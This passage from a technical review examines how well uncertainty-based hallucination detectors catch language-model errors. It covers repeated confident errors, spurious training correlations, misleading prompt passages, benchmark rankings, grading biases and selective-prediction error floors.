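P(True) and the probes don't use agreement, so their drops in performance are better evidence that repeated errors are hard to detect. Even in the model's hidden states, repeated errors resemble right answers more than scattered errors do.

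But neither score fell to chance. P(True) averaged 0.66 on repeated errors, ranging from 0.53 to 0.75. If it only measured agreement among samples, it should have done no better than semantic entropy here. P(True) seems to carry some information about correctness that the samples don't, though not enough to rely on.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. A detector can therefore perform worse on a larger model even though that model makes fewer mistakes. For example, a small model might make 100 repeated errors and 400 scattered ones, while a large model makes 100 of each. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on scattered ones for both models, its overall AUROC is 0.80 for the small model and 0.67 for the large one.

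The number of repeated errors can stay stable while the errors themselves change. A larger model might correct some repeated errors but start repeating a single wrong answer to questions that used to get several different ones. Counts alone don't show whether this happened or the same errors persisted.

Different models mostly repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This is encouraging, since models learn from overlapping text and could have shared many more errors. Some of the difference probably comes from size, because Llama-3.1-70B has five times as many parameters and likely knows more of the answers.

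Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. They fed the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two probes:

risk score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ was chosen using separate graded answers. On repeated errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on the familiar question set and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other.

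A second model can help even if it is no better than the first. On Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors in SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model that hadn't written the answers, scored 0.813 alone, and combining the two gave 0.845. Much of what these probes detect may therefore lie in the question and answer rather than in anything peculiar to the model that wrote the answer. Llama-3.1-70B helped most as a second model, with a combined score of 0.879.

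### Wrong answers to questions the model can get right

A model may repeat an error because it never learned the right answer, but it can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for the second kind of error in three steps.

1. They kept questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) that a model got right every time, in one greedy answer and five random samples.
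2. They asked each question again after some harmless extra text. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the text has a few spelling mistakes.
3. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured how certain it was of the wrong answer.

They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, the cut-off for "high certainty" was the value t that minimised

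(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty scores above the cut-off, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. The cut-off was based on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Using the natural mix, which has far more right answers, would have lowered the cut-off and counted more errors as certain.

Some of the errors classed as "high certainty" were only moderately certain. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the cut-off was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of its errors on TriviaQA with the child's prompt exceeded it. The instruction-tuned version was much more confident, with about 20% of its errors at 0.9 or above. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more so.

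The answer key may also have inflated the figures. Two of the six confident errors that Simhi and colleagues print look like correct answers. One model gave "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area, which is what the term means, but the expected answer was "biodiversity". Another answered that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*. She did in the 2018 series, but the expected answer was June Lockhart, who played the part in the 1960s. A correct answer marked wrong is especially likely to look like a confident error, because the model has good reason to be confident.

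Other examples are genuine mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could correctly answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but with the child's prompt it answered "hydrogen gas", with a probability of 0.98 and almost no semantic entropy.

To check that such errors weren't just noise, the researchers compared the confident errors from the two prompts using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. When they measured certainty by token probability, the similarity was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random subsets of the errors. The least certain errors also recurred more often than chance, at 10% to 29%, so part of the overlap arises because the model is easily led into error on some questions. But in every pairing of model and question set, the confident errors overlapped more than the least certain ones.

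These errors are rare among the questions a model knows. With the child's prompt, Mistral-7B got 691 of 19,607 TriviaQA questions wrong, or 3.5%. If 20% of those errors were confident, the model would be confidently wrong on about 7 in every 1,000 questions. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because strict filters removed 10% to 45% of the candidate errors.

These errors depend on the prompt, which is useful to developers. Resampling the prompt that caused the error may give the same wrong answer every time, but removing the extra text restores the right one. A detector that varies the prompt could therefore catch some errors that ordinary resampling misses. Simhi and colleagues also report that a probe-based method reduced these errors more than existing methods did.

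### Planting a pattern in the training data

Neither experiment shows why a model becomes confident in a falsehood. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence of a cause in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They built the cause into the training data and varied its strength.

The researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a full name and six attributes, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They trained small GPT-2-style models on 10,000 of these people, using fifty differently worded descriptions of each. They also linked surnames to attributes with a strength ρ. With probability ρ, a person got the attribute value assigned to their surname, and otherwise got one picked at random. This link is a spurious correlation, a pattern that often holds in the data but isn't what makes an answer true. Real data contain many such correlations, such as the one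 between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces.

The researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and changed their middle names to create people who were not in the data. They then asked the model where each real and altered person was born. A good detector would accept the answers about the real people and flag those about the altered people.

Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were of little use. The detectors included perplexity (based on average token log-probability), two forms of token entropy, a score based on the model's attention, and probes. The same thing happened when the researchers taught SmolLM2-1.7B, which was already trained on ordinary text, about the invented people.

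A simple calculation shows why entropy fails. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities and the person wasn't in the model's training data. If surnames carry no information, the model's best prediction gives each city equal probability, with an entropy of 4.61 nats. If ρ is 0.9, the surname's usual city gets a probability of about 0.90 and the entropy drops to 0.78, much closer to the entropy for a person the model knows. Consistent with this calculation, the models named the surname's usual attribute more often as ρ increased.

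Since only ρ changed between runs, the experiment shows that the correlation caused the detectors to fail. It also shows that models can make confident errors without misinformation in their training data, because every training sentence was true of the invented people.

However, the test counts every answer about an altered person as a hallucination, because that person doesn't exist. If the person were real and came from the same population, a guess based on the surname would be right about 90% of the time when ρ is 0.9, so the model's confidence would be well calibrated. The detectors fail to distinguish a fact the model has learned from a good guess. The difference matters most for exceptions, such as someone called Petrakov who was born in Lisbon. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* says existing detectors "fundamentally fail" under such correlations, which is fair for those exceptions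 but too strong for the guesses as a whole.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Stronger correlations made the models less likely to refuse when they should have, and less accurate about familiar people. Models with a billion parameters were no more resistant than those with 100 million.

The correlation can also involve a question's wording rather than its content. In another version, the researchers linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. Perplexity's AUROC was nearly 1 without this link and fell sharply as the link grew stronger.

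They also proved a result for a much simpler learner, kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples. Labels are +1 or −1. In one region of the data 99% of labels are +1, in another 99% are −1, and elsewhere they are random. With enough data, the learner's prediction for any new point in the first region is close to the average label there, 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A detector that flags predictions below some fixed threshold will therefore accept every point in that region, including the 1% whose label is −1. A learner that only memorised its examples would make unfamiliar cases easy to spot, but it couldn't generalise. The extension to language models relies on an idealised theory of very wide networks, so it supports the intuition better than it supports any particular failure rate.

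### Do the same patterns mislead real models?

No one controls ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used a proxy. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B each SimpleQA question ten times and took each model's most common answer. They then counted the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both something named in the question and something named in that answer, and divided by the number that mentioned either. They sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio.

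The models' stated confidence and the agreement among their samples both rose with the ratio. The researchers could run the full set of detectors only on the two smaller models, where every method got worse as the ratio rose. In the group with the highest ratios, most methods did barely better than guessing.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The ratio between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right one. The model seems to have based its answer on Adve's profession rather than on Adve herself.

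The results from this part of the study fit the proposed cause but don't establish it for these models, and they are weaker evidence than the synthetic experiment. The right answer to a question is also likely to share articles with the question's subject, so a high ratio doesn't show that a link is spurious. Questions with high ratios may also differ in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are.

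### False passages in the prompt

A prompt can also make a model confidently wrong without any change to its training. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) used questions from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from more than one passage. They asked each question with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a plausible but false passage written by GPT-4.1 mini. Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave fifteen answers per condition.

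They focused on questions that a model got right more than 60% of the time on its own but less than 40% of the time after reading a false passage. The models' uncertainty stayed low after they read the false passage and often fell, most of all for Gemma, even though the passage conflicted with what they had learned. Uncertainty also fell when a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones, so a passage made the models more certain whether or not it was true.

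The measure of uncertainty is unusual. For each token, Zhou and colleagues took the K highest of the numbers z that the model converts into probabilities, and computed

uncertainty = K / ((z₁ + 1) + (z₂ + 1) + … + (z_K + 1))

Adding 10 to every z would lower this score but leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The comparison also used only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty in each answer. Entropy or agreement might have changed by a different amount.

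It is also debatable whether the model made a mistake. The prompt limited it to the supplied sources, so a model that repeated a false passage was following its instructions. Its low uncertainty may have accurately reflected how clearly the passage answered the question. But someone who relies on the answer is still misinformed, and a detector that measures only uncertainty won't warn them.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) included tests with the opposite rule, in which a model should follow the supplied passage even when it contradicts real-world facts. Across six open models, semantic entropy worked on questions that exposed gaps in a model's knowledge but generally failed to detect answers that departed from the supplied text. Some answers would be correct under one of the two studies' rules and wrong under the other's, and the uncertainty scores were unreliable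 in both studies. A detector needs to compare an answer with the document it is based on, and it needs another source to check the document itself.

Zhou and colleagues also tested detectors without any passages. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. This fits the idea that token probabilities are least useful for falsehoods that many people believe, though the two sets differ in other ways.

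### Errors that survive rewording

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues sorted errors by whether a model could answer correctly when asked differently. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using up to thirty rewordings of each question and varying the instructions and sampling settings. None of these changes added information about the answer.

If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, they labelled it UNK, for expressed uncertainty, and didn't count it as a hallucination.

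The labels depend on how many rewordings the researchers try. If one more rewording produces the right answer, a confabulation is relabeled as a semantic illusion, but the reverse can't happen. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that no rewording could fix. About ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as thirty.

The researchers labelled the errors twice. The second time, they added an instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table also gives the average results of seven uncertainty-based detectors.

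| Type of error | Invited to express doubt? | Share of errors | Average risk score | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | No | 62% | 0.43 | 36% |
| Confabulation | No | 36% | 0.54 | 34% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | 2% | 0.61 | 23% |
| Semantic illusion | Yes | 64% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Confabulation | Yes | 4% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | Yes | 32% | 0.57 | 31% |

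The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model had expressed doubt. If a benchmark marks doubtful answers as errors, a detector can seem better at finding confident falsehoods than it is. Miss rates varied widely across the seven detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 points, so the averages are a poor guide to any one detector.

Inviting doubt cut the share of confabulations from 36% to 4%, which suggests that models will admit uncertainty about many of the questions they can't answer. But a single admission in any of the versions was enough to change the label, so a user who asks once may still get a confident wrong answer.

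The miss rate for confabulations rose from 34% to 50% because the invitation had removed most of the original confabulations from the group and left those that the model gave every time. So the rise also doesn't mean that the detectors became worse at the same task.

Kim and colleagues also compared detectors by the signal they use. Among the uncertainty methods, those that read the model's internal states were best at finding confabulations. Those that rely on what the model writes about its own confidence were worst, because a model that states a falsehood confidently writes nothing that expresses doubt.

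### Why "confabulation" is a confusing term

Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" for persistent errors, which are nearly the opposite of the changing errors that Farquhar and colleagues call by the same name. A statement such as "semantic entropy detects confabulations" can therefore be true in one paper and false in another. Kim and colleagues took the word from medicine, where it means false memories that fill a gap. Zhou and colleagues describe confabulations as arbitrary, but the errors they induced with false passages were consistent.

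A confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense also differs from a repeated error, because their test requires every answer to be wrong but doesn't require the answers to match. DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday would count as a confabulation if every other version of the question also drew a confident wrong date. Those guesses are scattered errors, which semantic entropy detects easily. The hydrogen gas answer counts as a semantic illusion instead, because the model answers the plain question correctly, but the model may still repeat the wrong answer in every sample of the longer prompt.

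This mixture may explain why, without the invitation to express doubt, the detectors missed confabulations about as often as semantic illusions. Each group probably contained both repeated and scattered errors. To check this, researchers would have to sort errors both by whether answers sampled from the same prompt agree and by whether any other prompt produces the right answer.

### How common repeated errors are

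The published percentages measure different things, so they can't be combined into one estimate. The 10% to 40% from Simhi and colleagues is a share of errors on questions the model had already answered correctly. The 36% and 4% from Kim and colleagues are shares of all errors, but they include errors that persist across prompts even when the wrong answers differ.

Even with one definition, the number of repeated errors depends on how the study is run. A study will find more of them in the same model if it uses few samples, a low temperature, or a loose grouping of answers by meaning. A faulty answer key adds correct answers to the count by marking them wrong. Questions built around misconceptions should also produce more repeated errors than ordinary trivia.

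Most of these experiments tested open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, released in 2024 or 2025, on short questions answered from memory. Wang and colleagues included GPT-5 but measured only its stated confidence and agreement. Today's strongest models reason for longer and can often look facts up, and the evidence is mixed on whether their errors would be mainly repeated or scattered. Scattered errors become rarer as models grow, and frontier models repeated their few mistakes on the law school admission test. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, however, longer reasoning increased the share of error that came from variance. Settling this would require grading many samples per question from current models and reporting repeated and scattered errors separately.

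## Benchmark comparisons of uncertainty scores

Benchmarks run many detectors on the same graded answers, so they can show whether a score that works on one task also works on another. In the broadest recent comparison, it often didn't. Agnimo and colleagues tested their 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three small models from 2023: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. They were limited to these models because one dataset has human labels only for answers by certain older models.

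Each task defines an error differently.

- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions based on Wikipedia. An answer is an error if it doesn't match the reference.
- LongWiki asks for long answers. A judge model checks each claim against Wikipedia, and an answer is an error if it has too few supported claims or too many unsupported ones.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist. The model makes an error if it accepts the premise.
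- RAGTruth gives the model a document to summarise or answer from. Human annotators marked anything the document didn't support, and one such statement makes the whole answer an error.

The table gives AUROC for some of the scores, averaged over the three models. Claim-conditioned probability is a token-probability score that is meant to ignore synonyms. It uses an entailment model to check whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning. The graph score measures how much sampled answers contradict one another.

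| Score | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Length-normalised log-probability | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Graph score | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
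| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Most scores did best on short factual answers, where the top ones reached an AUROC of about 0.75. But the models got 86% to 93% of the graded answers wrong there, so an AUROC that high wouldn't have made the accepted answers trustworthy. For example, if 870 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, it accepts 174 wrong answers and 65 right ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are wrong.

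P(True) did no better than guessing on any task. This may be due more to these models than to the method, since Tan and colleagues got much better results from P(True) with newer models of similar size.

### Whether a good score stays good

Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's τ to test whether the best uncertainty scores on one task were also the best on another. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of scores that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the same model on different tasks, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, so a score that beats another on one task has only about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task.

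Detector rankings were more consistent between models than between tasks. The τ between models was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. Developers should therefore test detectors on the intended task, and preferably with the intended model.

The lowest-ranked scores were more consistent across tasks and models than the highest-ranked ones. Two scores that measure how unusual a response's internal states are, without using grades, ranked in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, because the model generates it the same way as any other.

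A small change to a score can reverse how it ranks responses. On NonExistentRefusal with Llama-2-13B, sequence log-probability had an AUROC of 0.76. Dividing it by the number of tokens lowered the AUROC to 0.25, even though both scores use the same probabilities. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.87. The drop is probably because the model's errors were long, fluent descriptions of things that don't exist, so each token was easy to predict but the total uncertainty still grew with length.

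Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.32 on RAGTruth with Mistral, which means that unsupported answers tended to have lower entropy than supported ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.68, but a developer would need graded answers to know to reverse it.

### Answer length and faithfulness to a document

On RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, counting tokens did better than any uncertainty score, with an AUROC of 0.75. The next best was a score based on the model's attention, at 0.69. That score adds up contributions from every token, so it also tends to rise with length.

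People labelled these answers, so automatic grading doesn't explain the link with length. Longer answers have more chances to include something unsupported. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an unsupported statement, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of eighteen-sentence answers would contain at least one. These percentages happen to match the observed rates in the shortest and longest fifths of Llama-2-13B's answers.

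Within each fifth, token count had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, partly because the answers were similar in length. Sequence log-probability and claim-conditioned probability still worked within every fifth for Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but for both Llama models they fell to about chance or below. Uncertainty can therefore be informative about faithfulness to a document, but these results give no reason to expect that it will be for a given model.

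Poor results on RAGTruth don't show that an uncertainty score is poor at finding false statements, because a statement that the source document doesn't support may still be true.

### Which questions the scores flag

Two scores with similar AUROCs can still flag different questions. Chen and colleagues found little overlap between semantic entropy and P(True) in a test that also included a graph score. For each pair of scores, the table gives the Jaccard similarity between the sets of questions they rated most uncertain, using the top 10%, 20% and 30%. The last row shows the similarity expected from two random selections.

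| Pair of scores | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and graph score | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Graph score and P(True) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two random selections | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The low overlap between semantic entropy and the graph score is the most surprising result, because both measure how sampled answers differ in meaning. If each flagged 100 of 1,000 questions, they would share only about 24. The graph score overlapped more with P(True), which doesn't compare samples.

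Agnimo and colleagues found much closer agreement among some of their best-performing scores. Sequence log-probability, claim-conditioned probability and a method that adjusts log-probability using sampled answers had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with one another. All three start from the same token probabilities, which probably explains most of the difference. Agnimo and colleagues also calculated correlations across all answers, while Chen and colleagues looked only at the most uncertain ones.

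Because the overlap is low, the choice of score largely determines which answers a person gets to check. The overlap doesn't show which score is right, and two scores that catch different errors may work better together. Chen and colleagues also want researchers to report a score's average AUROC across a range of settings, such as sampling temperatures, instead of only its best result.

### False alarms on names

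A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is false. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues tested whether token-level scores could locate the errors. Their dataset, HalluEntity, divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941". GPT-4o labelled the units using existing fact-checks of the biographies, and the researchers corrected its labels by hand. About 15% of the units were false.

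For each method, a unit's score was the average over its tokens, and the threshold was the one that best balanced precision (the share of flagged units that were false) and recall (the share of false units flagged). The table shows results using probabilities from Llama-3-8B. SAR gives more weight to tokens that matter to the sentence's meaning. Focus includes only keywords, such as names and nouns, and passes some uncertainty from earlier words to later ones.

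| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

At its best threshold, claim-conditioned probability flagged every unit. An average biography has 120 units, 18 of them false. At these rates, token entropy would flag about 91 units, including 76 accurate ones. Focus would flag 31, including 19 accurate ones, and miss six of the false ones.

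The false alarms fell heavily on names, because a name can be hard to predict even when it is correct. Many film titles could follow "he starred in", so the correct one may have a low probability. Focus, for example, flagged the title *A Bronx Tale* where it was accurate. Token log-probability also indicated more uncertainty at the start of a sentence than at the end, although only 9% of the first six words were part of an error, compared with 36% of the last six.

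Focus's lead may also come partly from the labels. Yeh and colleagues counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as units and labelled them accurate. A score that ignores such words does better on the benchmark by ranking them as safe, even if it doesn't distinguish true names from false ones. Focus did have a high false-alarm rate on names.

The scores also measured the uncertainty of models that hadn't written the text. Yeh and colleagues tried 17 such models, and using a larger one usually made little difference. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have worked better, as GPT-3's did in the SelfCheckGPT experiments.

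### How grading changes the results

Every AUROC depends on the grades, and some grading mistakes do more harm than others. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), Santilli, Goliński and colleagues proved that mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty score pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

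measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion, so the ranking of the uncertainty scores stays the same, apart from sampling noise.

The ranking of uncertainty scores can change when the grader and an uncertainty score share a bias. Suppose a grader uses the word-overlap rule from Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, which accepts answers with ROUGE-L scores above 0.3, and a set of answers contains equal numbers of these four kinds.

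| Answer | Reference | Truth | Word overlap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Right | 1.00 | Right |
| Sydney | Canberra | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | Right | 0.29 | Wrong |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | Canberra | Wrong | 0 | Wrong |

A detector that only counts words and rates longer answers as riskier has a true AUROC of 0.5, because right and wrong answers are equally long. But under these grades, only the short "Paris" answers count as right. They tie with "Sydney" and rank as safer than both kinds of long answer, so the measured AUROC is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.83.

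A perfect detector would also get 0.83, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from a word counter. The perfect detector would rank "Paris" above both wrong answers but tie it with "The capital of France is Paris", which the grader marked wrong.

Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real tests of eight uncertainty scores, using seven graders, four models and four question sets. Answer length did about as well as established scores when the grader measured similarity to a reference answer, but came last when a language model graded the answers. Sequence log-probability also penalises length, and its ranking also changed a lot between graders.

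The cut-off for counting an answer as correct also causes problems. Researchers have used word-overlap cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0, and "The capital of France is Paris" would pass at 0.1. The cut-off that agreed best with human judgments varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were. Chen and colleagues reproduce results in which changing the cut-off changes the ranking of uncertainty scores.

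Counting only how many of the reference's words appear in the answer removes the penalty for length, but an answer can then count as right by listing several guesses. For example, "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" would count as a right answer about Australia's capital.

Language-model judges are the best automatic option so far. Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers, and two kinds of model-based judge agreed most closely with the human grades. Agnimo and colleagues got similar comparisons of uncertainty scores after replacing their Llama judge with Qwen, even though Qwen marked fewer claims in long answers as unsupported. But these judges, too, can share a bias with an uncertainty score, especially if the same model produces both. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

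Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, give another reason for that check. They compared automatic hallucination measures with human labels on five sets of chatbot replies and answers. GPT-4 did best on average but still made plenty of mistakes, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.74, where guessing would give 0.50 to 0.56. A measure of similarity to the source text scored 0.83 on one set, using a metric related to F1, but only 0.43 on another.

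Two of the automatic measures labelled every reply in two sets of chatbot replies a hallucination. Because most of the replies were hallucinations, their correct labels overlapped heavily with those of the better measures, which made the two look better than they were. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a "mirage". The measures also disagreed about refusals. Gemma models often declined to answer, and these refusals scored poorly on similarity to the source but well when GPT-4 graded them. If a benchmark mixes refusals with false answers, changing the grader can therefore change a detector's result.

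### What an average AUROC hides

Even when the answers are graded without mistakes, a detector with a high AUROC can miss confident errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 700 right and 300 wrong, and a detector ranks them by how much repeated samples agree.

| Agreement among samples | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 560 | 90 |
| Some disagree | 140 | 60 |
| Most disagree | 0 | 150 |

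The AUROC is 0.80, mainly because the detector ranks the 150 errors in the last row as riskier than every correct answer. But if a developer shows only the answers on which all samples agree, 90 of the 650 are wrong, or 14%. A stricter threshold can't reduce this error rate, because the detector gives all 650 the same score. An application that needs an error rate below 5% can't use this detector on its own.

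*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports floors like this in real models. In selective prediction, a system answers a question only when the risk score is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions rewritten without answer options (MedicalQA).

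The benchmark compared entropy-based scores with a probe that read the language model's internal state before the model answered. It also included a simple model trained to combine the probe with each entropy-based score. For each language model and question set, the benchmark used 700 questions for training, 150 to set the threshold and 150 for testing.

Semantic entropy gave a score of zero to many of Qwen3-4B's trivia answers, both right and wrong. The probe gave these answers a range of scores, and the wrong ones often got higher risk scores. Combining the two methods raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91.

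With Ministral-8B on the biomedical questions, thresholding the entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15% unless the model refused nearly every question. Adding the probe lowered this minimum error rate. But semantic entropy had a slightly higher AUROC alone (0.81) than with the probe (0.79), so AUROC would have favored the score with the higher minimum error rate. The difference in AUROC is well within the noise of a 150-question test.

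The next table averages the results over all four models. Excess area measures how much worse the risk-coverage trade-off is than with a perfect ranking. The last column shows the average gap between the actual error rate and targets between 5% and 30%. Lower is better for both.

| Questions | Score | AUROC | Excess area | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
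| TriviaQA | Probe | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Both | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| BioASQ | Probe | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| BioASQ | Both | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| MedicalQA | Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| MedicalQA | Probe | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| MedicalQA | Both | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps. For semantic entropy, though, the averages clearly support this only on trivia. Adding the probe moved semantic entropy further from its targets on the biomedical questions, mostly because of Qwen, and brought no improvement on the medical questions, where the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time.

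The probe helped more when combined with average token log-probability, which needs no repeated sampling. Adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 on trivia and from 0.66 to 0.73 on biomedical questions. The probe alone scored 0.80 and 0.72, so nearly all of the improvement came from the graded answers.

### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

Chen and colleagues propose counting the errors a detector catches with fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 right answers. The measure comes from research on privacy attacks, which try to determine whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. An attack that identifies even a few people with near certainty is a serious breach, even if its average performance looks no better than guessing. They argue that a detector's average performance likewise matters less than whether it fails on a dangerous answer.

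This measure is useful for an automatic filter, because people will soon stop using a filter that blocks many correct answers. It also needs a large test set, because with 150 questions a single false alarm exceeds the limit.

In the example of 1,000 answers, the detector would catch 150 of the 300 errors without flagging any right answers, which is an excellent result, but it would still miss all 90 errors on which the samples agreed. A strict limit on false alarms tests a detector on the answers it rates as riskiest, and confident errors are among those it rates as safest.

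Chen and colleagues mention calculating AUROC separately for the most and least uncertain answers, a simpler option that they treat as only a first step. This exposes the problem, because the AUROC is 0.5, or chance level, for the 650 answers on which all samples agree. The error rate among the answers a detector rates as safest would be easier to interpret, since it measures how often users would see a false answer at the strictest setting.

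## Tests of predictors trained on graded answers

How well an outcome-based detector works on new questions depends on what it learns from the grades. It may learn which topics the model is weak on, or it may learn little more than how consistent the model's answers are, which a developer can measure without grading them.

### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict P(IK), the share of their own sampled answers to a question that are right. They added a small output layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question and returns a number from 0 to 1, and they fine-tuned the whole model along with it. Each question went into the training data 30 times, once for each sampled answer. If 20 answers were right, 20 copies had the label "I know" and 10 had "I don't know". With p as the layer's prediction, the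 training loss for that question was

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 20/30, so the layer learns to predict the share of right answers.

The table gives the AUROC for a 52-billion-parameter model. Here the AUROC measures how well the prediction separates questions the model usually gets right from the others.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and code |
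|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying a missing word in a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictor trained on trivia generalized well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. On the missing-word task, it gave consistently low scores, so it was also poorly calibrated.

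The predictor responded sensibly to extra text in the prompt, though it had been trained only on bare questions. It gave an 18% chance of a correct answer when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame preceded the question. For maths problems, it gave lower estimates with misleading hints than with sound ones, but misleading hints still raised its estimates somewhat.

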